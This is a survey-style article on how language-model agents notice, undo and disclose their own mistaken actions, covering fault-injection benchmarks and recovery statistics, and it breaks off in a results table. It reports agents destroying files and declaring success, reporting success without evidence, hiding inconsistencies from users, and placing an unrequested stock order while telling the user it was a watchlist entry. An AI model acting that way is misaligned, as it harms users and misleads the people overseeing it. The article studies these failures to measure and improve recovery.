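# Self-correction and error recovery by language-model agents after mistaken actions

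## What counts as a mistaken action, a recovery and lasting damage

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses tools to work towards a goal. Agents run commands, edit files, change customer records and click through websites, and some of those actions are wrong. Error recovery is what an agent does after a wrong action. The agent may notice the error and undo it, stop and tell the person it works for, or carry on as if nothing had happened. Most tests that measure recovery separately from ordinary task performance date from 2025 and 2026.

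### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model a request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of the tools, the harness executes the call and adds the result to the record, and the model reads the record and writes its next step. Most agents alternate between reasoning and acting in this way, according to *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems fail. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, after the paper that introduced it. A run is one attempt at one task from start to finish, and the trace is its step-by-step record. In a test, the harness also scores the run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of "an agent" measures the model and its harness together.

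Each step can change both the agent's record of events and the world, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls the epistemic state and the world state. The harness can always restore an earlier record by deleting the latest messages, but it can undo only some changes to the world. If an agent alters a row in a customer database, the row stays altered after the conversation closes, even if the record is cut back. The agent's account of a run can therefore differ from the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

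Errors also build on each other, because the agent bases each step on the last result. *Remediation*, a July 2025 blog post by Vanlightly, retells a case involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new sub-directory. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent treated it as a success. Each move to the missing directory then destroyed a file. The agent listed the old directory, found it empty and declared that stage complete. A successful move would also have left the old directory empty, so this check could not have revealed the failure.

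### When an action is a mistake

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a test of error recovery, mentions a less dramatic case that is more useful for definitions. A phone company's customer-service agent enables roaming, which lets a phone use other companies' networks abroad, on the wrong line. The tool carries out the call as written and returns a success message. Suppose the customer has two lines and is about to travel with one of them.

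A mistaken action is one that the agent meant as help but that was wrong given the request, the rules and what the agent could know at the time. Dokme and colleagues add rules for borderline cases. An action that differs from the expected solution but serves the request equally well is not an error. A customer's later approval does not authorise an earlier action. A failed call changes nothing, so there is nothing to repair. The "action anomalies" of Wang and colleagues are a wider class that includes malformed calls and system failures that never affected a record.

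The roaming mistake is a natural error, meaning one an agent makes by itself while attempting a task. Many experiments instead use injected faults, which the experimenters introduce deliberately, for instance by breaking a tool.

Errors also differ in how visible they are. Loud errors come with an error message or some other sign of failure, while quiet errors return a normal-looking or successful result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares the two using deliberately faulty tools. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of quiet errors are probably false alarms.

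The roaming error is harder to see than a wrong value from a broken tool, because the success message is true. Roaming is on for the line the agent named, but that line doesn't match the customer's request. The agent can find the error only by going back and comparing the two.

### The stages of recovery

To recover after enabling roaming on the wrong line, an agent has to notice the mistake and then avoid making it worse. Dokme and colleagues recorded runs in which the agent instead enabled roaming on the wrong line a second time or bought extra data for it.

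Correction means fixing the effect of the mistaken action, here by switching roaming off on the wrong line. Switching it on for the right line completes the customer's request but leaves the error in place. A test that scores only task completion can miss the uncorrected error. In one of the three environments that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of 84 successful runs ended with the original error still in place.

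A correction also has to last. Agents sometimes reverse their own repairs a few steps later, so the *SecondChance* harness checks the affected record at every state it can observe as well as at the end.

Disclosure means telling the user or operator about the error. An agent can fail to do this even when it did not cause the original fault. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that "fail twice" when a tool fails and the agent then reports success without the evidence to justify it. In the roaming case, a customer who is told that everything is ready may find out abroad that the phone does not work, and learn about the other line from the bill.

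Complete recovery means that the agent has corrected the error, damaged nothing else and finished the task. When there is a user, Dokme and colleagues also require that the agent achieved what the user wanted, broke no company rule, made no false claim and disclosed the error, either before or after the repair. Asking permission first is optional because, they argue, the repair only restores the customer's own settings and asking takes an extra turn. This is debatable, since an agent that has just misread the account might misread it again, and they also report a stricter score that requires consent. A middle category, correction only, would be a good enough result for many businesses. It covers runs in which the agent fixes the error but leaves the request unfinished, and either admits the error or passes the customer to a human.

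Agents can pass or fail these stages in almost any combination. Some admit an error but never fix it, and others fix it without reporting it. A single "recovery rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages it includes.

### Transient errors and lasting damage

A transient error is one whose effect is gone by the end of the run. Lasting damage is a harmful effect that remains when the run ends. Both terms describe the state of the world, not whether the agent deserves credit. For example, if an agent turns off roaming on the wrong phone line and the customer later asks for it to be off on every line, the error disappears without the agent having noticed it.

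The end of the run is also a somewhat arbitrary time to check for damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) stresses that people may lose time or suffer serious harm before anyone corrects a fixable mistake. With those reservations, the rate of lasting damage is roughly the rate at which agents make mistakes multiplied by the share of mistakes that nobody corrects.

### Which effects can be undone

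Research on which actions can be undone predates language models. *POLAR* (2026) traces one line of work to classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, where an action is reversible if some further sequence restores the state before it. Another line comes from databases. In the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, a long transaction is split into smaller steps, and if one fails, the system runs compensating steps for those already completed.

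*Revisable by Design* turns this into definitions for agents, leaving aside actions that only read. An action $a$ is reversible if there is an inverse $a^{-1}$ such that

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id},$$

which means that doing $a$ and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some other action brings the world into an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost would be prohibitive. Ticking a box on a form and unticking it before submission is reversible, an example from *Task-State Governance* (2026). A refund compensates for a wrong charge, and a follow-up message compensates for a mistaken one. An email that the wrong person has read is final, since, as Vanlightly puts it, nobody can unread it.

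The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. *Task-State Governance* classes completed payments as irreversible, although shops routinely refund them. Waghmare and Sufi warn, however, that a refund function may not repair every consequence. They drafted ratings on a five-level scale for 536 tools that agents can call, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of 148 reviewed ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement concerned assumptions about who could carry out the repair and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

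Their conditions for exact restoration make those assumptions explicit. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The roaming error normally meets these conditions because the old setting was "off", the agent can restore it, and nobody has acted on the change. Once the phone has connected abroad and run up charges, the same action moves to another class, because switching roaming off no longer restores everything and the company can only compensate with a credit on the bill.

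Another case from Dokme and colleagues shows that whether an error can be repaired depends on what counts as a repair. A user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order for one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but not remove it, and its order counter only goes up. Most people would accept a cancellation, but the test requires the order book to return to its earlier state, so the error counts as impossible to fix.

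An error is fixable if the agent can still correct it with the actions available to it. Dokme and colleagues checked this before testing any model, either by executing a repair or by proving from the system's code that none exists. Of their 129 errors, they demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and left 57 as unknown. Without these labels, a low correction rate could mean either that the agents are weak or that the errors can't be fixed. Repair also depends on preparation, since a deleted file is recoverable if a backup exists, so Vanlightly counts logs, stored versions and read-only backups as preconditions for repair.

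Rollback restores a saved earlier state in full instead of repairing the current one step by step. On a shared system, this can erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. This brought back the original text but deleted the second writer's changes. A merging procedure kept both sets of changes when they affected separate paragraphs, and did not go ahead when they overlapped.

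### What "more capable" can mean

Studies of whether more capable models recover better define "more capable" in different ways. Some compare a newer generation of models with an older one, and some compare models with more parameters to models with fewer. Others give one model more room to reason before it acts, or rank models by their scores on general benchmarks.

These orderings can disagree. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is newer than Qwen3-235B but has far fewer parameters, and with repair guidance it completed more recoveries in all three of Dokme and colleagues' environments. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort and switched reasoning off for several other models, so their ranking might differ with longer reasoning.

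A different weakness of general scores is that an agent can score well by rarely making mistakes, even if it is poor at repairing them. Its few errors may also be the difficult ones, so comparing how often two agents fix their own errors can mislead. One solution is to save a copy of the environment and the history just after an error and let every agent resume from this saved state.

### Earlier work on correcting text

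Before agents were in wide use, researchers studied self-correction in written answers. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Judges' preference for GPT-4's dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On mathematics the score barely moved, from 92.9% to 93.1%, because models could not tell that anything was wrong. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested agents that acted over many steps. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote itself a short lesson and tried again with the lesson in view. In a text simulation of household chores, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of attempts. The experimenters reset the simulated house before each new attempt, so the agent never had to undo the effects of earlier ones.

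Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the reported progress in self-correction came from outside help. In some earlier experiments, including *Reflexion*, the system used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. With that signal, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of self-review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer on these problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Some gains also came from vague first instructions. On a *Self-Refine* task that asked for a text using 20 to 30 given words, telling the model in the first prompt to include all of them gave 81.8% coverage, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%. Huang and colleagues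 recommended feedback from outside the model, such as the result of running its code.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite side, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a self-correction "blind spot". In 2024, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, which changes the question from what a model can do when prompted to what it can learn. Another paper found that language models cannot find reasoning errors but can correct them when given the location. That result does not fully carry over to agents, since Dokme and colleagues found that, for most models, pointing out the wrong action hardly raised the rate of correction.

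Every action an agent takes returns a result, so the agent automatically gets the outside feedback that Huang and colleagues recommended. That can be enough after a loud error. After a quiet one, the agent has to check for itself, for example by rereading the customer's record, and nothing in the last result prompts it to. The agent also cannot simply start again, as it could with a mathematics problem, where a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. Its second attempt at the customer's request begins with roaming already on for the wrong line.

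## Experiments that inject faults: do agents notice?

Engineers have long broken systems on purpose to find their weaknesses, and companies that run large online services even introduce controlled failures into live systems to find problems before customers do. The method suits agents because the harness sits between the model and its tools, so it can return an error, withhold the answer or change a number when the agent calls a tool at a chosen step. Experimenters know what went wrong and when, can give every model the same fault, and can run the same task without it for comparison. PALADIN, a method from 2025, uses injected errors to train agents, but most fault-injection studies only test them.

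An ordinary program that receives a bad value simply uses it, but an agent usually writes a sentence or two before its next step. A reader can often tell from those sentences whether the agent treated the value as a problem.

### Announced errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, by Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University, separates noticing a fault from responding to it and from recovering. Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use whose environments are small Python programs that simulate things like a file system, a trading account or a car's controls. In each run a scripted user makes several requests in turn, typically five. Every task came in five versions, one without a fault and four with a single injected fault:

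- In a timeout, the call fails with an error that says so.
- With a missing tool, the harness reports that the tool is no longer available.
- With a renamed parameter, the harness rejects the call as if someone had changed the names of the tool's inputs.
- In silent corruption, the call succeeds but the harness alters the value it returns. It may shift a number by 20 to 60 percent, drop an item from a list or replace a field. The underlying record stays correct.

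Of the injected faults, only the corrupted value is a quiet error. The six models were three matched pairs from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, each pairing a model that reasons at length before acting with one that does not. Each model ran twice on every version of every task, which gave 1,440 runs. Another 480 runs with the Claude pair tested an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. Excluding runs in which the fault never occurred because the agent didn't call the affected tool left 1,694.

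To measure whether agents noticed faults, Kraishan had another language model read one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also coded 92 runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9% of them, which is high enough to compare large groups of runs but too low to trust any single verdict.

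Agents noticed the three loud faults at almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though a timeout needs a retry, a missing tool needs a new plan and a renamed parameter needs a reworded call. The most likely explanation is that agents react to the presence of an error message and pay less attention to what a result contains. The rate for corrupted values was 58.8%. The false-alarm rate in fault-free runs was 26.8%, and if it was the same for corrupted values, agents really caught roughly 44% of them.

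The corrupted results often contained enough evidence to show they were wrong, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that was shorter than it had been a moment before. In some runs where the agent missed the fault, it glossed over the inconsistency when reporting to the user.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found an even larger gap with a different design. Their test, ToolMaze, independently varies whether a fault is explicit and whether it goes away when the agent retries. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted an agent as having recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no other route existed.

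Agents warned about possible tool failures recovered from 81.4% of explicit temporary faults. When a temporary fault instead produced a plausible wrong value, the recovery rate was about 28%, a drop of 53.75 percentage points. For permanent faults, the rate fell from 38.1% to about 18%. This drop is smaller partly because agents already did badly on explicit permanent faults.

### Whether a warning helps

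The two studies got different results with warnings. Kraishan added a line to the Claude pair's instructions asking them to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The line made no measurable difference. The pair noticed corrupted values 60.6% of the time without it and 59.6% with it.

*When Tools Fail* warned agents that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. When tools temporarily returned wrong values, this warning raised task completion from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 6.25% to 7.50% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B.

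The wording may account for some of this, since telling an agent that its tools may return false values gives it more information than a general request to check. The models also differ, and Kraishan's null result covers only one model family. Zhu, Ma and colleagues used the warning only in runs that contained a fault, so their test does not show whether it also makes agents distrust correct results. An agent that already raises a false alarm in a quarter of ordinary cases could become tiresome if the warning led it to raise more.

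### Two fault-free runs often end differently

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the state of the environment at the end of each faulty run with its state after a separate, fault-free run by the same model on the same task. The agent had recovered only if every recorded field matched. This method avoids penalizing a model for failing to recover on a task it could not do in the first place.

The difficulty is that agents are inconsistent. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Kraishan used a setting that allows a lot of randomness and a service that cannot repeat the same random choices. A different decision early in a run can change everything that follows. When Kraishan compared fault-free runs of the same model on the same task, they ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84.4% for the Claude model without extended reasoning, and 41.7% for both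 DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 reasoning model.

A harmless fault would therefore produce a recovery rate of about 63%, not 100%. The table gives Kraishan's results for each version of the tasks.

| Version | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | none |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
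| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowers recovery, which Kraishan attributes to the fact that retrying cannot restore a lost capability. The effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values all stay within ordinary variation. A single timeout would appear to ruin 40% of runs if the baseline were perfect agreement.

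The same problem affects any score that uses one clean run as its reference, but how much depends on the scoring method. A test that checks only whether the agent met the user's goal would allow more variation than one that requires every field to match. A noisy baseline can also hide small but real effects.

The good score for wrong values may also include some failures. In Kraishan's design, the agent reads the corrupted value while the environment keeps the true one. An agent that tells the user a false account balance can still count as having recovered, because it hasn't changed any record.

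Agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6%) or not (55.7%). Those raw figures mix different types of fault, and corruption is both hard to notice and easy to recover from. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher for agents that noticed. When Kraishan compared runs that shared both fault type and model, the advantage shrank to about 1.3 times and was no longer statistically reliable. Perhaps the models that notice more are simply better at the tasks.

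Agents in Kraishan's study rarely got stuck repeating an identical call. Depending on the fault, between 12.5% and 22.2% of runs contained at least three consecutive calls to one tool, but fewer than 2% contained three identical calls, since agents usually changed the inputs when they tried again.

### Reasoning, model size and backup plans

In Kraishan's matched pairs of models, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The non-reasoning versions recovered 2.4 points more often, a difference well within chance. Kraishan suggests that extended reasoning may help an agent think of another course of action more than it helps the agent check a returned value.

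This result is tentative. Most of the effect comes from the Qwen pair, where the reasoning version noticed faults 16.6 points less often. The Claude difference depends on the analysis method, and the DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness never executed them. The judge also counted an agent as unaware if it noticed a fault but didn't mention it. A reasoning model might settle a doubt while thinking and then write only its next step, which would look like noticing less and acting more. Three pairs are too few to settle whether the reasoning version is safer when tools are unreliable, but these results don't suggest that it is.

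Model size is more clearly related to performance, especially on tasks without faults. Across the six open-weight models in *When Tools Fail*, each tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in task completion without faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery. These gains come from a straight line fitted to only six models, all of which recovered from quiet faults so rarely that there was little room for differences to appear.

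Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, reached a similar conclusion for an obvious fault. They wrote 4,450 functions for querying databases and 830 questions, each answerable in two separate ways. When the agent called its first suitable function, the harness could disable that function and return a message saying it was disabled, while the other route stayed open. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, GPT-4o's fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and three open-weight models lost between 39% and 45% of their original scores. Larger versions of the same model answered more questions overall but did not withstand the fault any better.

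Here the agents already knew about the problem, so their difficulty was finding another plan. Between 53% and 66% of all failures came from searches that never found the right function. In a simpler version with only three functions, all visible from the start, one model performed almost as well when its first choice became unavailable. When Wang, Hager and colleagues made no correct function available, Llama 3.3 often gave up, while Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of steps. All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the test shows that an agent can read an error message correctly and still not know what to do next.

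### Repeating an action that had worked

The timeout is the most familiar loud error, and the usual response is to try again. That can be dangerous when the call changes something. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to renew a subscription. The service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the charge went through. If it repeats the call, the customer pays twice, but if the request had never reached the service, not repeating it would let the subscription lapse.

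Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, built a test around this problem. It contains 36 workflows in eight fields, including payments, databases, messaging and cloud services, and the main results come from 12 workflows that they kept aside during development. Agents do each workflow in pairs of runs from the same starting conditions, one normal and one in which the harness drops the acknowledgement of a call that has taken effect. This lets the experimenters separate agents that cannot recover from agents that could not do the task anyway. They define the conditional recovery success rate as

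$$\mathrm{CRSR} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i},$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the normal run in pair $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ is the same for the run with the fault. Pairs in which the agent failed without any fault drop out. A faulty run succeeds only if the goal is met and the log of calls shows that every required effect happened exactly once. Two small Llama models succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, or 83.5%, and recovered in 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, or 46.7%.

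The experimenters set a fixed policy for responding to errors. Under plain retry, the software repeats a failed call up to three times, waiting longer before each attempt. In another version, it attaches a key to each call so that services that support such keys can recognise and ignore repeats. In the table, the recovery columns include only pairs where the normal run succeeded, while the duplicates column covers all pairs.

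| Model | Success without the fault | Recovery, plain retry | Recovery, keys attached | Runs with duplicate effects, plain retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 3B, combined | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The two newer models recovered about half as often as the small Llama models. This does not show that more capable models are worse at recovery, because the retry policy determined the most important decision for them. The estimates are also very uncertain, since there were only 12 workflows. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.8 Flash under plain retry runs from 2.7% to 43.9%. The smaller Llama model scored higher than the larger one, 54.2% against 44.5%, but that difference could easily be chance too.

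The service receiving the request mattered much more. In five workflows with no protection against repeats, such as sending an urgent alert or renewing a customer's service contract, plain retry with the Llama models duplicated the effect in all 400 runs. Moving traffic to a new version of a cloud service succeeded every time, because repeating the instruction sets the same route again. In the subscription renewal, recovery rose from 40% to 100% once the software attached keys, because the payment service could recognise them. When Sah and colleagues gave all 12 services this ability, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened because the company hosting the model returned an invalid response before the agent had called any tool.

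The timing of the fault mattered just as much. If the connection failed before the action took effect, plain retry recovered in 78.4% of cases for the two newer models, with no duplicates in pairs where the normal run had succeeded. If it failed afterwards, plain retry recovered in 21.5%. An agent can receive the same timeout message in both situations, so it can't tell from the message alone whether to retry.

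After their main experiment, Sah and colleagues added a policy of checking before repeating the call. On four workflows with the newer models, it raised recovery after a lost acknowledgement from 43.1% to 75.0%. When the fault occurred halfway through a change, plain retry never recovered on those four workflows, and checking first helped only with the cloud service. In the software-release workflow, a leftover lock file blocked any further change, and in the storage workflow, the check could not detect the half-finished upload. In such cases, an agent may know that something is wrong but have no permitted action that would fix it.

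In a wider audit, the checking policy scored 100% on all 11 workflows that agents could complete without the fault, but this is partly a result of the test's design. In seven of them, the check could not show what had happened, and the policy was not to repeat the call. That was always right because the harness dropped the acknowledgement only after the action had succeeded. If some of the lost calls had never reached the service, not repeating them would have left work undone.

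Variation between clean runs is a smaller problem here than in Kraishan's study, because the models ran with much less randomness, the score depends on goals and duplicates instead of identical end states, and the Llama agents passed every clean run on eight of the 12 workflows. On the other four, an agent that succeeded once might have failed a second time even without an injected fault, so some apparent failures to recover may be ordinary failures.

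Sah and colleagues describe their results as evidence that competence and recovery are separate abilities. The results do show that success under normal conditions does not predict success after a lost acknowledgement. However, the experiments provide little evidence about whether agents would check for themselves if the software left the decision to them.

### Other agents' errors and one's own

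The faults described so far come from the tools. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead studies wrong tool use within a conversation. Its test, ReflecTool-Bench, has 968 annotated dialogues covering 10 domains and 88 tools, with some errors injected on the user's side and others on the assistant's. In one task, the model diagnoses an error in somebody else's conversation. In the other, it has to find and repair a mistake in its own earlier tool use.

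The 12 models reliably identified errors that came from the user but struggled with those that came from the assistant, and they performed much worse when examining themselves than when diagnosing others. This resembles the "blind spot" that *Self-Correction Bench* describes for written answers. The models may do worse on their own errors because a model reading its own record also reads the reasoning that led to the mistake, which may still look convincing. Errors may also be easier to find when criticism is the whole task. Dokme and colleagues class the errors in this test as mostly synthetic, so a model's "own" mistake may be one that somebody wrote into its side of the conversation. If models already do worse on those, they seem unlikely to do better on errors they really made.

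Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, score separate parts of a model's response to an error. They took correct records of tool use, cut them off at a random step and inserted an error there, either a mistake in the call or a failure of the environment. The model then had to take the next step. GPT-4o detected 78.7% of the mistaken calls, and its corrections had the right inputs 80.3% of the time. When the environment failed and the right response was to try the call again, GPT-4o scored only 21.0%. Qwen2.5-72B detected 86.1% of the mistaken calls but could name the type of error only 52.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was the best at retrying, with 63.1%.

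These differences suggest that "recovery" covers several skills, and that a model can have some without the others. Training specifically for tool use did not provide these skills. Three small models trained this way had overall scores between 0.1% and 33.8%, while general-purpose models of similar size scored between 43.8% and 58.6%.

Before building this test, Huang, Fang and colleagues also measured how well models recovered from errors that arose in four existing tests of tool use. GPT-4o recovered from 54.4% of them in the easiest case, and from 17.4%, 22.2% and 28.6% in the others. These rates are much lower than its scores for correcting inserted mistakes. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but injected errors may be easier to deal with than those agents encounter in ordinary use.

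### Where injected faults differ from real mistakes

Some researchers try to make injected faults more realistic. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests agents that call several tools at once, which allows new errors, such as starting two steps together when one needs the other's result. It defines 14 types of error, some taken from a large collection of records of models' own attempts, and alters other records to include them. The types taken from those records are mistakes that models have made, but the agent under test still meets an error that someone else placed in its history.

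An agent's own mistakes are probably harder for it to handle than these faults. In most fault-injection experiments, the agent chose the right action and something else went wrong, so it can keep its plan and retry or look for another way. After its own mistake, the plan may be wrong. The misunderstanding that led to the error is also still in the record, and an agent that checks its work against that misunderstanding will find nothing wrong.

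Most injected faults also come with a signal. Dokme and colleagues criticize *UndoBench*, *Hell or High Water*, *CRITICTOOL* and *ParaRecover* for this, where a failure or a missing acknowledgement reveals the error. The corrupted values in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* and *When Tools Fail* are closer to a real quiet error, but the tool has still returned something false, and a careful reader can sometimes see that it does not fit.

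The roaming case also differs from these tests in that an unwanted change already exists and no tool has malfunctioned. Kraishan designed the faults so that they never leave the environment half-changed, and a disabled function in *Hell or High Water* leaves nothing to undo. Among these tests, only *UndoBench* systematically checks for unwanted effects in the outside world, and there the safest course is usually to avoid causing them.

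## Agents resumed from the same uncorrected error

For *SecondChance*, which came out in November 2026, Dokme and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology collected quiet errors that agents had made themselves. They let ten open-weight models attempt ordinary tasks, searched the runs for wrong actions that had changed something, and saved a copy of the environment and the conversation just after each action they selected. Twelve models then resumed from the same copies. Two tests of desktop agents, CUA-Recovery and GUI-RobustEval, also start from agents' own errors, but neither includes a user whom the agent could inform.

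### From 4,568 runs to 129 saved errors

The tasks come from three existing benchmarks. The customer-service tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), in which both the agent and a simulated customer have tools. The agent might change a setting on the account while the customer has to change one on the phone. Dokme and colleagues used tasks from a phone company and a bank. The banking tasks probably come from the extension that *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes, where the agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 linked documents. The second group comes from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which Kraishan used. The third comes from AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate personal applications and a set of tests checks the resulting databases.

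The ten models produced 4,568 valid runs on 487 tasks, and 1,517 of those runs succeeded. Dokme and colleagues searched both successful and failed runs. Their software replayed each run and flagged changes that differed from the task's reference solution, such as a wrong value in a field, altered protected information or an unwanted record. It flagged 1,886 candidate errors in 1,185 runs.

About three quarters of the candidates came from the Berkeley tasks. To keep these from dominating, the experimenters grouped the candidates by environment, kind of error and size of the model that made the error, then took one from each group in turn, with at most two per task. They chose the errors without looking at how well any model later recovered. This left 129 errors, with 38 from customer service, 37 from the Berkeley tasks and 54 from AppWorld. Because the experimenters balanced the sample, it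 can't show how often agents make such errors.

An AI system scanned the 129 selected candidates for doubtful cases, to remove any that were valid alternatives to the reference solution, and 27 were reviewed individually. The other 102 were checked only by the replay and the scan, so a few may not be real errors. Each saved state contains exactly one detected error that still needs repair, although the conversation can show earlier errors that the agent had already undone.

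### Which errors an agent could fix

The table breaks the fixability labels down by group of tasks.

| Tasks | Fix demonstrated | Proven impossible | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company and bank | 18 | 4 | 16 | 38 |
| Berkeley | 19 | 11 | 7 | 37 |
| AppWorld | 20 | 0 | 34 | 54 |
| All | 57 | 15 | 57 | 129 |

The results were consistent with the labels, as no run corrected an error from the "impossible" column. Runs corrected only four of the 57 unknown ones. The most a perfect agent could correct is therefore somewhere between 47% of the 129 errors (the 57 demonstrated fixes plus those four) and 88% (everything not proven impossible), so the overall recovery rates below are lower than they would be on fixable errors alone.

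A demonstrated fix shows that some sequence of permitted actions repairs the error, but the agent may not have the information to find that sequence, and the rest of the task may no longer be achievable. The experimenters also demonstrated a route to complete recovery for all 19 of the fixable Berkeley errors, but for only four of the 18 customer-service errors. Complete recovery was possible for more than those four, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol later completed 13 of the 18 tasks with a repair plan.

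### Four levels of help

Each model resumed from each saved state four times, with more help each time:

- Without help, it simply continues the conversation.
- With a notice, it also reads one sentence: "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake."
- With the location, the sentence also identifies the wrong action, for example the call that enabled roaming, with its inputs and its place in the conversation.
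- With a repair plan, the agent gets a description of what the action changed, a verified way to undo it if one exists, and guidance on when to involve the user.

The plans omit any value that appears only in the reference solution and never invent the customer's consent. If the error cannot be fixed, the plan states this and covers the remaining steps of telling the user, limiting the consequences and finishing the task.

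For each run, the harness restores a fresh copy of the saved state and checks it before the model acts, but it never repairs the error. In the customer-service tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 plays the customer and replies to the new agent. The ten open-weight models resumed from all 129 errors, while GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol resumed only from those outside AppWorld. One run for each combination of model, error and level of help makes 5,760 runs. The experimenters left out 12 of these, in three groups of four, because one run in each group could not be completed. Another 63 runs gave no usable result, mostly because the software serving the model rejected the saved conversation, and the experimenters counted these as failures.

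### How the harness scores a run

The harness uses mechanical checks to score separately whether the agent corrected the error, completed the task and left protected information intact.

When a customer-service run passes the mechanical checks, another language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the conversation without knowing which model produced it. It judges whether the agent told the customer about the error, made a false claim, or achieved what the customer wanted, and it must cite messages as evidence. The experimenters settle cases that remain unclear after a recheck. Two of them also judged ten conversations without seeing Qwen's answers, and both agreed with it on all 60 answers. Ten conversations are a small sample, but the low correction rates do not depend on Qwen's judgments, because a run that leaves the error in place fails the mechanical checks first.

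Disclosure in runs that fail to recover is a weaker measure, because the same judge decides whether any message to the customer admitted the error, and nobody checked these judgments by hand. The harness does require a quotation from the conversation, and it counted the 32 of 1,795 judgments without a matching quotation as no admission.

### Results without help and with a repair plan

Agents rarely recovered. Without help, the models corrected 2% of errors and completed 2% of recoveries. With a repair plan, they corrected 11% of errors and completed 5% of recoveries. The table pools all the environments in which each model ran.

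| Model | Corrected, no help | Complete recovery, no help | Corrected, with plan | Complete recovery, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
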